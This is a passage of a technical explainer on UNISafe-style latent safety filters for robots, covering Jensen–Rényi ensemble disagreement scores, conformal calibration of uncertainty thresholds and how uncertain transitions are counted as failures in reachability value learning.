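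### Measuring disagreement between Gaussians

The entropy split requires the entropy of the averaged forecast. When the members predict Gaussians, this forecast is a mixture of Gaussians, whose Shannon entropy has no exact formula. For two members, the disagreement score based on Shannon entropy is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *On a Variational Definition for the Jensen-Shannon Symmetrization of Distances* confirms that this divergence has no closed form for Gaussians. Estimating it from random samples would be too slow for a high-dimensional latent state, because the filter must compute the score at every imagined step.

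UNISafe therefore replaces ordinary entropy with quadratic Rényi entropy, a related measure of spread defined for a distribution p as:

H₂ = −log ∫ p(z)² dz

The disagreement score then becomes the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which is the Rényi entropy of the mixture minus the average Rényi entropy of the members. The integral of a product of two Gaussians has an exact formula, so this score does too. For K members it is:

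u = −log[ (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ D(i, j) ] + (1/K) Σᵢ log D(i, i)

D(i, j) = |Φ|^(−1/2) · exp(−½ Δᵀ Φ⁻¹ Δ)

The large sigmas in the first line are sums over members. Δ is the difference between the means of members i and j, and Φ is the sum of their variance matrices. D(i, j) measures how much the two predictions overlap.

For two members that predict a single number, with means of −1 and 1 and each with variance 1, Φ = 2 and Δ² = 4. Each member's overlap with itself is 1/√2, or about 0.707. The overlap between the two is 0.707 × e⁻¹, or about 0.260. The average of the four overlaps is 0.484, so the score is −log 0.484 + log 0.707, which is about 0.38.

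| Means | Variance of each member | Variance of the means | Jensen–Rényi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the members agree that the outcome is random, so the score is zero. In the other two rows, the means are equally far apart, so a score based on the variance of the means would be the same for both. But when each prediction has a variance of 1, the means are only two standard deviations apart and the predictions overlap considerably. When each has a variance of 0.04, the means are ten standard deviations apart and the predictions cannot both be right.

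The score in the last row is at its limit. When K members have equal variances, the score cannot exceed log K, because each prediction overlaps completely with itself. This limit is 0.69 for two members, 1.61 for five and 2.30 for ten, and unequal variances only lower it. Once the predictions no longer overlap, moving them further apart does not change the score. If four of five members agree exactly and the fifth member's prediction does not overlap with theirs, the score is only 0.39.

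Small differences add up across dimensions. If two members' means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in one dimension, the score is about 0.001. The same difference in each of 500 dimensions gives a score of 0.44, and a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation in each gives 0.69. The score can therefore detect many slight disagreements together, but it may reach its limit before any single part of the prediction looks unusual. A useful threshold depends on the number of members and dimensions, so a designer has to set it from data.

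Another drawback of quadratic Rényi entropy is that the Jensen–Rényi score can be negative, unlike disagreement computed with ordinary entropy. For two members with equal means and variances of 1 and 100, the score is about −0.09. These members disagree greatly about how random the outcome is, yet a filter that flags only high scores would treat them as agreeing completely.

### How the scores compared on the Dubins car

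Seo and colleagues compared several scores in the same unseen-hazard test they used for the density detectors, where the car must stay near the center line. They checked each filter's classifications and also let its safety policy drive from random starting positions, recording how often the whole drive was safe.

| Score | Safe states labeled safe | Unsafe states labeled safe | Balanced accuracy | Safe drives |
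|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 93.1% | 4.9% | 0.941 | 96.7% |
| Variance of the members' means | 88.8% | 2.8% | 0.930 | 93.8% |
| Ensemble of RSSM transition models | 84.6% | 2.4% | 0.911 | 92.5% |
| Largest predicted variance | 78.5% | 11.9% | 0.834 | 79.0% |

The largest predicted variance did worst on every measure. It uses only each member's estimate of randomness and doesn't measure whether the members agree. The filter based on it rejected many safe states and still let through more than twice as many unsafe ones as the Jensen–Rényi filter.

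The other three were close. The variance of the means and the RSSM ensemble missed fewer unsafe states than the Jensen–Rényi score, but they refused more safe ones. The safety policy did best with the Jensen–Rényi score, with which 3.3% of drives were unsafe, compared with 6.2% for the variance of the means. The results have no error ranges, so gaps this small may partly reflect chance. Seo and colleagues note that this car's motion contains little randomness, which leaves the more careful score little to separate from model ignorance. They report larger differences in robot manipulation, where images and contact make outcomes less predictable.

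Researchers also disagree about whether the variance of the means confuses the two kinds of uncertainty. Seo and colleagues argue that it does. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use this score to guide exploration and discard unreliable imagined rollouts, and they argue that it copes well with random environments. As an ensemble receives more data about a random outcome, its members' predictions converge, so their variance falls even though the outcome remains random.

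Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different amounts of data. Suppose each member estimates a mean from its own 25 recordings. The typical error of each estimate is one fifth of the outcome's standard deviation, so the members' means vary by about 0.2 if that standard deviation is 1, and by about 0.02 if it is 0.1. The variance of the means is therefore 100 times higher in the noisier case, even though the members have had the same amount of data. With unlimited data, the variance would fall to zero in both cases, as Liu and colleagues say. With a limited dataset, a single threshold on the variance would mainly flag the noisy transitions.

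The Jensen–Rényi score avoids this because it measures the distance between the means relative to the predicted variance, so it is about the same in both cases. But dividing by the variance can also hide a dangerous disagreement. If the members predict a large variance, the score might be modest even when one member predicts that the block will stay on the ledge and another predicts that it will fall. UNISafe would then evaluate the action by its average imagined outcome.

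### When several outcomes are possible

A Gaussian has a single peak, so it describes the slippery block badly. The block ends up at −1 or +1, but an ensemble member with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 predicts that it will most likely stop in the middle. Seo and colleagues list this as a limitation of UNISafe for systems with several distinct outcomes.

The mismatch can also hide differences. Suppose one account of the block puts it at −1 or +1 with equal probability, while another puts it at 0 with probability 3/4 and at −2 or +2 with probability 1/8 each. The two accounts have no positions in common, but both have mean 0 and variance 1. Members that could express only a mean and a variance would give identical predictions for them, so the disagreement score would be zero.

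Guilhoto and colleagues address this with ensemble members that each predict a mixture of several Gaussians. They use the ordinary entropy split, but its exact value has no formula for these mixtures, so they derive a lower bound. On three test problems with several possible outcomes, choosing new training data by this bound worked at least as well as every alternative they tried, including the variance of the predictions. They did not test it in a world model or a safety filter. UNISafe's score could use such members without an approximation, because quadratic Rényi entropy has an exact formula for any mixture of Gaussians. However, Seo and colleagues used one Gaussian per member.

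### When the ensemble and the world model make different errors

UNISafe's ensemble measures how closely the predictions of several small networks agree on the recorded transitions. The world model, a separate network with a different training objective, generates the imagined futures. The ensemble members may agree on the correct next state while the world model predicts a wrong one, for example because it has learned that part of the dynamics poorly. The filter uses the ensemble only for the uncertainty score, so it would accept the wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate ensemble may not faithfully capture the world model's uncertainty, and that a prediction can be wrong even where the data look familiar.

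The ensemble can also repeat the world model's errors without its members disagreeing. They all receive latent states from the same frozen encoder, so if the encoder has left out the glass bottle, they will all predict a clear floor.

The score also covers only one step at a time. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement can stay low while a long rollout drifts from reality.

### Why different random seeds are not an ensemble

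Models that refine random noise into a prediction, such as Hansen and Wang's, can predict a different future for each random seed. Running several seeds looks like a way to obtain an ensemble with little compute, but researchers disagree about what the differences between the predictions mean.

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, treat them as possible real outcomes. Once the past images and the robot's actions are fixed, the video their models generate depends only on the starting noise. They therefore search for noise that produces a plausible failure, such as a spill or a collision. If a failure has a 5% chance of appearing in each sample, ten random samples will miss it about 60% of the time. On video models for driving and robot manipulation, the search raised the share of such outcomes detected from 54% to 94%.

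*How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) treats a similar kind of variation as epistemic uncertainty. It fixes a latent variable that expresses what the video should contain, generates several videos from it, and measures how much they differ. The reasoning is that a model with little knowledge of a subject will produce inconsistent videos of it.

The framework of Guilhoto and colleagues helps explain the conflict. It gives a model two random inputs, one that selects a hypothesis about how the world works and one that selects an outcome under that hypothesis. A trained generative model is a single hypothesis, and a new seed changes only the outcome. The spread across seeds should reflect real randomness where training data are plentiful, but where data are missing it depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. The spread may then be wide, which would explain why Hansen and Wang found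 that rollouts were worse when seeds varied more, or it may be narrow, with every seed wrongly predicting the same harmless future.

If half of a model's samples show the block falling left, the model may have learned that frequency from a thousand recordings, or it may have had too little data to predict the fall. Drawing more samples from the same model cannot distinguish these cases. Comparing separately trained models could, but training several large video models takes a lot of compute. Seo and colleagues avoided this by training a small ensemble alongside the world model.

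## Choosing the uncertainty level that counts as unfamiliar

UNISafe treats a transition as a failure when its disagreement score u exceeds a threshold ε. The filter rejects ordinary behavior that the world model predicts well if ε is too low, and accepts hallucinated futures if it is too high.

With examples of both familiar and unfamiliar transitions, a designer could choose the ε that separates them best. Familiar examples are easy to get from recordings held out of training. But a block tower can fall in many ways that nobody has recorded, and the uncertainty score for one such fall is a poor predictor of the scores for the others. Seo and colleagues therefore set ε from familiar recordings alone, using a statistical method called conformal prediction.

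### Conformal prediction

Suppose a designer has 19 held-out recordings, each with a single score, and sets the threshold at the highest score. The designer then makes a twentieth recording in the same way. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list, so it has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of exceeding the threshold.

This argument works whatever the score measures and however its values are distributed. For N held-out scores and a tolerated error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

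k = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The new score is at or below this threshold with probability at least 1 − α. If k is larger than N, no finite threshold is high enough, so an error rate of 5% requires at least 19 recordings.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the N + 1 scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but scores can also be exchangeable without being independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that any mixture of exchangeable distributions is also exchangeable. For example, if all 20 recordings come from one day with unusual lighting, their scores may resemble one another, but every ordering is still equally likely. Steps within a recording are not exchangeable if scores rise as the gripper approaches a block, because later steps then tend to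 have higher scores.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) stresses that the guarantee holds even for a useless score. If the score were random noise, a 5% threshold would flag about 5% of familiar recordings and about 5% of unfamiliar ones.

### Calibrating on whole trajectories

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, met the problem of dependent steps in a robot that follows plans written by a language model. Their solution was to treat each sequence of steps as one data point and to score it by its worst step. Seo and colleagues adapt this to UNISafe as follows:

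1. They compute u for every transition in N held-out trajectories.
2. For each trajectory, they take the (1 − α_trans) quantile of its scores and call it Q. With α_trans = 0.05, about 95% of the trajectory's transitions score no higher than Q.
3. They sort the N values of Q and use the k-th smallest as the threshold ε̂, with k = ⌈(1 − α_cal)(N + 1)⌉.

For a new trajectory τ from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the guarantee is:

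P(Q_τ ≤ ε̂) ≥ 1 − α_cal

With both error levels at 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the transitions in a new familiar trajectory exceed the threshold. In a trajectory of 100 transitions, that allows up to five false alarms.

The limit for a single transition is looser. The guarantee allows every transition to be a false alarm in 5% of trajectories, and up to 5% of transitions to be false alarms in the rest, so the overall share could reach 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%. Seo and colleagues say they aim to limit the rate for single transitions to α_cal. This procedure does not quite ensure that, although the real rate may be much lower.

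They used the procedure for the Dubins car, the simulated block-pulling task, and a game of Jenga in which a real robot arm pulls a block from a tower and places it on top. For Jenga, 0.9 × 31 = 27.9, which rounds up to 28, so the threshold is the 28th smallest score.

| Task | Held-out trajectories | α_cal and α_trans | Score chosen as threshold | Share of familiar trajectories over the threshold, unlucky case |
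|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenga | 30 | 0.10 | 28th smallest | 19.5% |
| Block pulling | 100 | 0.05 | 96th smallest | 8.9% |
| Dubins car | 500 | 0.05 | 476th smallest | 6.7% |

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that the designer might have collected, but a real robot has only one set, which may contain unusually low scores. If the trajectories are independent, the share of familiar trajectories that stay within the threshold follows a Beta distribution whose spread depends on N. The last column gives the false-alarm share that one in 20 calibration sets would exceed. For Jenga, it is almost twice the nominal 10%.

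Ren and colleagues dealt with this by collecting 400 calibration examples and tightening the error level until the desired rate held with 99% probability over the choice of calibration set. With only 30 trajectories, Seo and colleagues would have had to set the threshold at the largest score to be 95% sure that at most 10% of familiar Jenga trajectories exceed it.

### Why the maximum makes a poor score

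Setting α_trans to zero would score each trajectory by its highest u, as Ren and colleagues scored a sequence by its worst step. This would give a simpler and stronger guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, a familiar trajectory would cause no false alarms. But Seo and colleagues found that this sets the threshold so high that many unfamiliar transitions pass as familiar. They attribute this mainly to noise in the ensemble's scores.

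In a hypothetical example, familiar transitions normally score below 0.3, but 1% of them spuriously score 1.0. Unfamiliar transitions score 0.6. If the spurious scores are independent, about 63% of 100-step familiar trajectories contain at least one and so have a maximum of 1.0. The 95th percentile of these maxima is then also 1.0, and if it is used as the threshold, every unfamiliar transition falls below it and is treated as familiar.

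With the 95% quantile, jumps affect a trajectory's score only if the trajectory contains at least six, which happens in fewer than one in 1,000 trajectories. The threshold stays below 0.3 and catches all the unfamiliar transitions. It also raises a few false alarms in many familiar trajectories, and each alarm may interrupt the robot's task.

Smoothing the scores over time before taking the maximum also reduces the effect of isolated jumps. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) do this in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, using a 50-step window that gives recent scores the most weight. Their monitor checks for failures in a two-armed robot plugging in data-center cables. Smoothing suits a monitor that judges whole trajectories, but it could delay a filter that has to reject a single dangerous action.

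### How much the threshold matters

Seo and colleagues tested the threshold's effect in the unseen-hazard version of the Dubins car task. They raised and lowered the calibrated threshold by 0.3, trained a new safety value function each time, and compared its classifications with the exact grid solution.

| Threshold | Safe states labeled safe | Unsafe states labeled unsafe | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
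| Calibrated, minus 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibrated | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Calibrated, plus 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

Lowering the threshold made the filter reject more safe states but catch almost no additional unsafe ones, while raising it made the filter miss more than half of the unsafe states. With ten ensemble members of equal variance, the score can range from 0 to 2.30, so a shift of 0.3 is only 13% of that range.

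The threshold looks especially important in this test because the training data contained no failures, so the filter could detect the hazard only by its unfamiliarity. When the data include labeled failures, the margin function catches some failures that a high threshold misses. The test also covers only three thresholds on one simple task, so it does not show that the calibrated value is the best. The calibration procedure does not optimize balanced accuracy, since it never uses an unsafe state.

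### A limit on false alarms only

The conformal guarantee limits how often familiar trajectories raise too many false alarms, but not how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses. If the encoder leaves a hazard out of the latent state, or the ensemble members all make the same mistake, a dangerous transition can have an uncertainty score as low as an ordinary one's. The filter would then accept it without violating the guarantee.

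For example, in the cable-plugging study, Ward and colleagues calibrated several scores in the same way, each to accept 85% of familiar trajectories, then tested them on nine recorded failures. The table shows averages over 32 random splits of the familiar recordings.

| Score | Familiar trajectories accepted | Failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Spread predicted by the world model | 88% | 95% |
| Density of the latent state | 87% | 91% |
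| Latent prediction error | 88% | 88% |
| Distance to the nearest safe example | 81% | 55% |
| Image reconstruction error | 81% | 46% |
| Smoothness of the motion | 65% | 25% |

At the same nominal level, the share of failures caught ranged from 25% to 95%. Some scores were also well below the 85% target for familiar trajectories. Ward and colleagues think this is because they had only seven trajectories to set each threshold and seven to test it.

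Even when the false-alarm rate is low, most alarms can be false if unfamiliar transitions are rare. Seo and colleagues argue that a transition above the threshold can reliably count as unfamiliar, because familiar ones rarely score so high. But suppose 10 of 1,000 transitions are unfamiliar, and the filter flags all of them along with 5% of the other 990. It then flags about 60 transitions, and only one in six of those is unfamiliar.

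The guarantee also covers the mixture of familiar trajectories as a whole, not each kind within it. In the circular-obstacle data, 50 of the 1,050 drives (4.8%) were random. If the calibration data had the same mix, every random drive could exceed the threshold without breaking a 5% limit. Calibrating each kind of drive separately would prevent this but require at least 19 held-out drives of each kind.

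A designer with recordings of a known hazard can instead calibrate the filter on them to limit how often it misses that hazard. Kim and colleagues did this for the opaque bottle of rice, using 50 recorded spills and a target of missing at most 12% of them. The filter refused to pour when the predicted chance of a spill reached 2% with color images alone, or 24% with the touch sensor as well. Both versions missed 14% of spills, close to the target. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* proves a similar limit for any encoder and any score. Limiting the miss rate to 2% requires at least 49 held-out unsafe actions.

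These limits apply only to new hazards that are exchangeable with the recorded ones, so they can't cover the unrecorded kinds of failure that UNISafe is meant to handle.

Seo and colleagues say their guarantee covers one component of the filter. The guarantee does not limit how often the robot fails, because that also depends on the learned safety value function and the safety policy.

### When the filter changes the trajectories

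The held-out trajectories come from the same data collection as the training set. A deployed robot takes a different mix of actions, chosen partly by its task policy and partly by the filter. The critic's training also applies the threshold to imagined transitions, which depend on the actions the safety policy selects. Neither set of transitions is exchangeable with the held-out ones, so the 95% figure no longer strictly applies.

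Uncertainty scores may be lower than in the recordings if the filter steers the robot back toward familiar behavior, which would mean fewer false alarms. A new task policy may raise the scores.

In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the coverage probability falls by at most d if the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions is at most d. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. If d were 0.2, a 95% guarantee would fall to no less than 75%. Zhou and colleagues assume the limit d in their theorem but do not estimate it.

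In their experiments with simulated cruise control, a calibrated limit failed on data unlike the data used to set it. They used 500 single transitions to set a limit that prediction errors should stay within 90% of the time. On separate test transitions with random cruising actions, 97% of errors did. But in each of 120 drives of up to 500 steps, at least one error exceeded the limit. Nearly all of these excess errors occurred while the car ahead was braking or speeding up, which the predictor did not forecast. The filter still kept a safe distance in 79% of the drives.

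Calibrating on whole drives removes the mismatch between single steps and long episodes, but it is circular. Zhou and colleagues point out that using the new limit changes the filter, which changes the drives, so the limit must be calibrated again. UNISafe has the same problem, because its threshold helps determine the safety policy.

Some researchers correct the threshold after each change of policy instead. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) raises it by an amount proportional to the largest difference between the old and new policies, and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar offset. Raising the threshold makes the robot more cautious in the planning method, where the threshold is the size of a safety zone, but it makes the filter in UNISafe more permissive. Applied to UNISafe, the same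 correction would restore the limit on false alarms by letting more unfamiliar transitions through.

Reweighting the calibration data to match the new trajectories is another option, but it requires knowing how much more or less likely each trajectory has become. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that this is hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces. Cao and Bansal avoid these estimates by adjusting their filter's uncertainty level while the robot runs, using the prediction errors it observes.

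## Counting uncertain latent states as failures

A filter with a calibrated threshold can pick out the imagined transitions that are unlike its training data. A simple monitor would raise an alarm when the robot is about to make such a transition, when every remaining action may also be unfamiliar. UNISafe instead counts the transition as a failure, so its safety policy learns to avoid the states that lead there.

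### The augmented state and margin

Seo and colleagues attach the uncertainty score to the latent state:

z̃ₜ = (zₜ, uₜ)

uₜ₊₁ = D(zₜ, aₜ)

D is the ensemble's disagreement about the result of action a in state z. It scores the transition, and the resulting state carries that score. This matters because a hallucinated state can look ordinary. When the imagined Dubins car jumps out of the rectangle, its latent state may be the same as that of a car that has been in open space all along, in which case the two differ only in u.

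The failure set now contains the known failures and every state reached by a transition above the threshold ε:

F̃ = { ℓ(z) < 0 } ∪ { u > ε }

The margin function combines the two conditions:

ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

The positive constant κ converts uncertainty into the units of the margin. Suppose that ε is 0.5, κ is 1, the known margin is 0.8 and u is 0.9. The second term is then −0.4, so the state is a failure, and a higher known margin wouldn't change that.

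The formula also lowers the margin of some familiar transitions. At u = 0.45, the second term is 0.05, so a filter with a switching threshold δ of 0.1 would reject the transition even though its score is below ε. The formula effectively lowers the uncertainty threshold by δ/κ, which is 0.1 here and would be 0.02 with κ = 5. Seo and colleagues describe their implementation with a simpler rule, which gives every transition above the uncertainty threshold a margin of −κ.

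### Following one uncertain transition backward

In an invented example, a robot arm has to pull a block from a tower. It can pull the block straight out, as in the recordings, or twist it first. No recording shows what happens when the arm moves a twisted block, so every action after the twist is unfamiliar. The world model predicts that the tower stays up.

The table again uses ε = 0.5 and κ = 1, without discounting. It assumes that the robot can remain in either final state through familiar transitions with u = 0.1.

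| Latent state | Known margin | u on arrival | Value without the uncertainty term | Value with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower standing after the arm moves the twisted block (imagined) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Block twisted | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Block pulled straight out | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gripper beside the tower (start) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Without the uncertainty term, twisting looks safer (a value of 0.7) than pulling straight (0.6), so the safety policy would choose the hallucinated route.

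With the term, the imagined tower has a margin of −0.4. The twisted block is a familiar state with a good margin, but every action from it leads to an uncertain transition, so the backup gives it a value of min{0.7, 0.4, −0.4} = −0.4. At the start, the robot can choose the straight pull instead, which keeps the value there at 0.4. The filter now rejects the twist, one step before the model's predictions become unreliable.

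If the recordings also showed the arm untwisting the block, the twisted state would have a familiar way out and could keep a positive value, because the backup marks a state as unsafe only when all of its actions lead to failure.

Without discounting, κ has no effect on which states are unsafe, because only the sign of the value matters. With discounting, κ affects how many steps before an uncertain transition the value turns negative. In this example, at γ = 0.9, a chain of familiar states with a known margin of 0.7 would have negative values for the last six steps before the transition, or the last 12 with κ = 5. At the γ of 0.9999 that Seo and colleagues use, the values would be negative for thousands of steps with either κ.

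Yu and colleagues trained a filter with a slightly different rule that counts a latent state as a failure if every available action from it scores above the threshold. The twisted block is such a state. UNISafe also classifies these states as unsafe, through one step of the backup, so the two rules should give nearly the same unsafe set when they use the same scores. In a simulated block-pulling task with 1,000 trials, Yu and colleagues' filter reduced failures from 24% to 20% with an ordinary world model. With sensitivity shaping, which makes the model respond more strongly to actions, failures fell to 15%. UNISafe roughly halved failures in a similar task, but the two groups used different task policies, so the results aren't directly comparable.

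### One flagged transition is enough

The safety Bellman equation keeps the lowest margin along a path, so a single transition that scores above the threshold makes the path a failure. Averaging the scores would hide that transition. If a rollout has one score of 0.9 and 29 scores of 0.1, the average is only 0.13, far below a threshold of 0.5, but the lowest margin is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4.

This limits the harm from the fading disagreement that Berger and colleagues found in long rollouts, but only if the disagreement exceeds the threshold when the rollout enters unfamiliar states.

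Yu and colleagues show how an ensemble can fail to detect entry into an uncertain latent state. They changed recorded steering commands near an obstacle by increasing amounts. In some cases the ensemble's disagreement fell as the command moved further from the recorded one, because all the members had the same weak response to steering. In 200 simulated drives with random steering, a filter based on ensemble disagreement kept the car safe only 38% of the time, and sensitivity shaping raised this to 44%.

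That filter checked only the next transition. In tests on a real robot, Yu and colleagues paired the ensemble with a reachability-based filter that looks further ahead. This combination kept the robot safe in 15% of trials with the ordinary world model and 75% with the shaped one. Seo and colleagues' ensemble did much better in their unseen-hazard test, where about 97% of drives were safe. The robots, hazards and training data all differed, so a designer can't assume that an ensemble will detect the entry in a new task.

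The minimum also preserves false alarms. If each familiar transition had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, a fixed path of 100 transitions would contain at least one false alarm more than 99% of the time. The filter remains usable because the robot can choose among actions. With three actions available at each step, all three would trigger false alarms at the same step in only about 1% of 100-step paths.

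### The critic does not take the uncertainty as an input

In Seo and colleagues' implementation for the robot arm, the critic receives only the latent state z and an action, although the augmented state also includes u. The critic learns about uncertainty through its training margins.

Leaving out u loses nothing in principle. The present score affects the present margin but has no influence on what the robot can do next. Without discounting, the value of the augmented state is therefore:

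V(z, u) = min{ κ(ε − u), V(z) }

Here V(z) is the value when the score of the arriving transition is ignored. It still includes the uncertainty of all later transitions. The filter can check the two parts separately, and it replaces the task policy's action a if either condition holds:

- D(z, a) > ε, so the proposed transition is itself unfamiliar;
- Q(z′, π(z′)) ≤ δ, so the critic expects trouble after it.

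Q is the critic's estimate and π is the safety policy. The direct check on D works even where the critic is wrong, but it covers only the next transition. Avoiding uncertain transitions further ahead depends on what the critic has learned.

During training, this shortcut works only if the penalty goes to the state and action that produced the uncertain transition. If it went to the resulting state instead, the open-space state in the car example would have a low margin when the car jumped there and a high one when it drove there normally. A critic that doesn't receive u would average the two, and if jumps were rare, the penalty would almost disappear.

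### The benefit when failure data are scarce

In the Dubins car's circular-obstacle test, the uncertainty term cut the share of unsafe states labeled safe from 30% to 5%. It also raised the safety rate for the 181 hard starts from 63% to 82%. The filter became a little stricter, correctly labeling about 93% of the safe states, compared with 98% for LatentSafe.

This advantage disappeared once Seo and colleagues added enough random drives to the data. The table compares the advantage with the accuracy of the failure classifier, which supplies the known margin for both filters.

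| Random drives | Failures among recorded states | Accuracy of the failure classifier | UNISafe's lead over LatentSafe in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.00 |

UNISafe's lead follows the classifier's accuracy more closely than it follows the amount of data. At 100 random drives, the classifier got slightly worse and the lead grew again. The uncertainty term therefore seems to compensate for a weak classifier as well as for hallucinated dynamics. With 500 or more random drives, the extra caution had no measurable downside in this task.

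The result depends partly on information that a real robot would not have. A car that avoids the central obstacle may drive off the edge of the map. This is safe, but it is not in the world model's training data, so UNISafe would count it as a failure. Seo and colleagues therefore tracked the car's true position and dropped the uncertainty penalty outside the map. On a real robot, a designer would need another way to recognize unfamiliar but harmless regions.

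### Adding a goal to the safety problem

A filter that only avoids failure can give a high value to standing still. A reach-avoid problem also requires the robot to reach a goal. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this problem to reinforcement learning. It needs a second function, the target margin r(z), which is positive at the goal and negative elsewhere. With their signs reversed to match the convention used here, and with UNISafe's margin in place of the known one, the equation becomes:

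V(z, u) = min{ ℓ̃(z, u), max{ r(z), max over a of V(z′, u′) } }

The inner maximum takes the larger of two values, one for counting the present state as the arrival and one for continuing. The outer minimum keeps the result from being positive if the robot fails on the way. A positive value means that the robot can reach the goal with no known failure or uncertain transition up to and including its arrival.

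In the tower example, suppose the goal is to place the block on top, with r = 0.5 there and −0.2 everywhere else. Waiting beside the tower forever now has a value of −0.2, because the robot never reaches the goal, compared with 0.4 in the safety-only version.

The uncertainty term also guards against imagined successes. If the world model predicts that an unrecorded movement will put the block on top, the target margin is 0.5. But if u is 0.9, ℓ̃ is −0.4 and the predicted state doesn't count as reaching the target. This could be useful because Xu and colleagues often found world models predicting success for actions that fail.

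The disadvantage is that the goal may be reachable only through unfamiliar transitions. Every option, including waiting, then has a negative value, so the filter cannot approve any of them. A safety-only filter could at least let the robot wait.

For learning, Hsu and colleagues use a discounted version:

V = (1 − γ) min{ ℓ̃, r } + γ min{ ℓ̃, max{ r, max over a of V′ } }

They prove that, for any discount factor, the robot can safely reach the goal from every state with a positive value, provided that the dynamics are exact. The safety-only equation lacks this guarantee. In the candy-bag example, it gave a positive value to a state from which a spill was unavoidable, because the discount factor was low.

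Hsu and colleagues tested the equation on simulated systems, including a lunar lander, without a latent world model or an uncertainty term. No study found so far tests the equation with UNISafe's uncertainty term in a latent world model.

The most similar method is *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026), a monitor for robots that learn by imitation. Its margin combines three scores: whether the object is in view, how closely the camera image resembles the demonstrations, and how good the grip would be. Ahmed and Begum describe it as a reach-avoid method, but its backup keeps only the lowest margin along the path and has no separate target term. It learns from about 500 simulated rollouts per task, without a world model.

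Ahmed and Begum add the three scores with learned weights and subtract a threshold, so good scores can outweigh an unfamiliar image, which UNISafe's minimum doesn't allow. For example, with equal weights of 1/3 and a threshold of 0.5, scores of 1, 1 and 0 would give a positive margin of 0.17.

### Soft penalties for uncertainty

The idea of avoiding uncertain predictions comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from recorded data alone. MOReL and MOPO, both from 2020, learn a model of the dynamics and train a policy on its predictions. MOReL ends an imagined episode with a penalty when it enters a poorly known region, while MOPO subtracts a penalty from each reward in proportion to the uncertainty. Seo and colleagues cite this line of work as an inspiration for UNISafe.

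LOMPO, a later method for robots that use cameras, also applies a soft penalty. Seo and colleagues used it to train a task policy for their block-pulling task, with their own disagreement score in the reward:

reward = predicted task reward − 0.5 · D(z, a)

They then ran this policy with and without a UNISafe filter. The hard setting varies the blocks' size, weight and friction.

| Setting | Filter | Safe success | Failure | Neither |
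|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 36% | 63% | 1% |
| Normal | UNISafe | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| Hard | None | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Hard | UNISafe | 41% | 36% | 23% |

The penalty alone did not make the policy safe. With five ensemble members, the disagreement score is at most about 1.6, so the penalty is at most 0.8 per step. Seo and colleagues gave another policy in the same task a reward of 10 for success. If LOMPO's learned reward had a similar scale, one imagined success could offset the penalty for 12 steps of maximum uncertainty.

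The penalty was still useful, since the policy learned no meaningful behavior without it. A larger penalty might have worked better, but Seo and colleagues report only one weight. They also compared a task policy with the same policy plus a filter, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a soft penalty within a safety value function.

Soft penalties are still used. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), on training robot hands, penalizes the actor for ensemble disagreement, for dropping the object, and for situations in which a human operator would take over. A penalty on the actor's immediate choice makes an uncertain action less attractive. Unlike UNISafe's margin, it doesn't by itself lower the value of the earlier states that lead there.

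A filter can also use novelty detection without treating unfamiliar states as failures. LUCID, the worst-case method by Seo and Bajcsy, ignores unfamiliar outcomes because a search that counted them as failures could label almost any action unsafe. Cao and Bansal keep the original failure set and lower the safety value according to the prediction errors the robot observes at runtime.

### Conservative value learning

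Another approach leaves out the uncertainty score and trains the critic to give low values to actions that the recordings don't contain. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does this by adding a term to the critic's loss:

α · [ log Σₐ exp Q(z, a) − average Q(z, a) over recorded actions ]

The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions. Minimizing it pushes down the highest values, while the second part pushes up the values of recorded actions. If a recorded action has a value of 0.3 and an unrecorded one has 0.8, the first training step lowers the unrecorded value and raises the recorded one by equal amounts.

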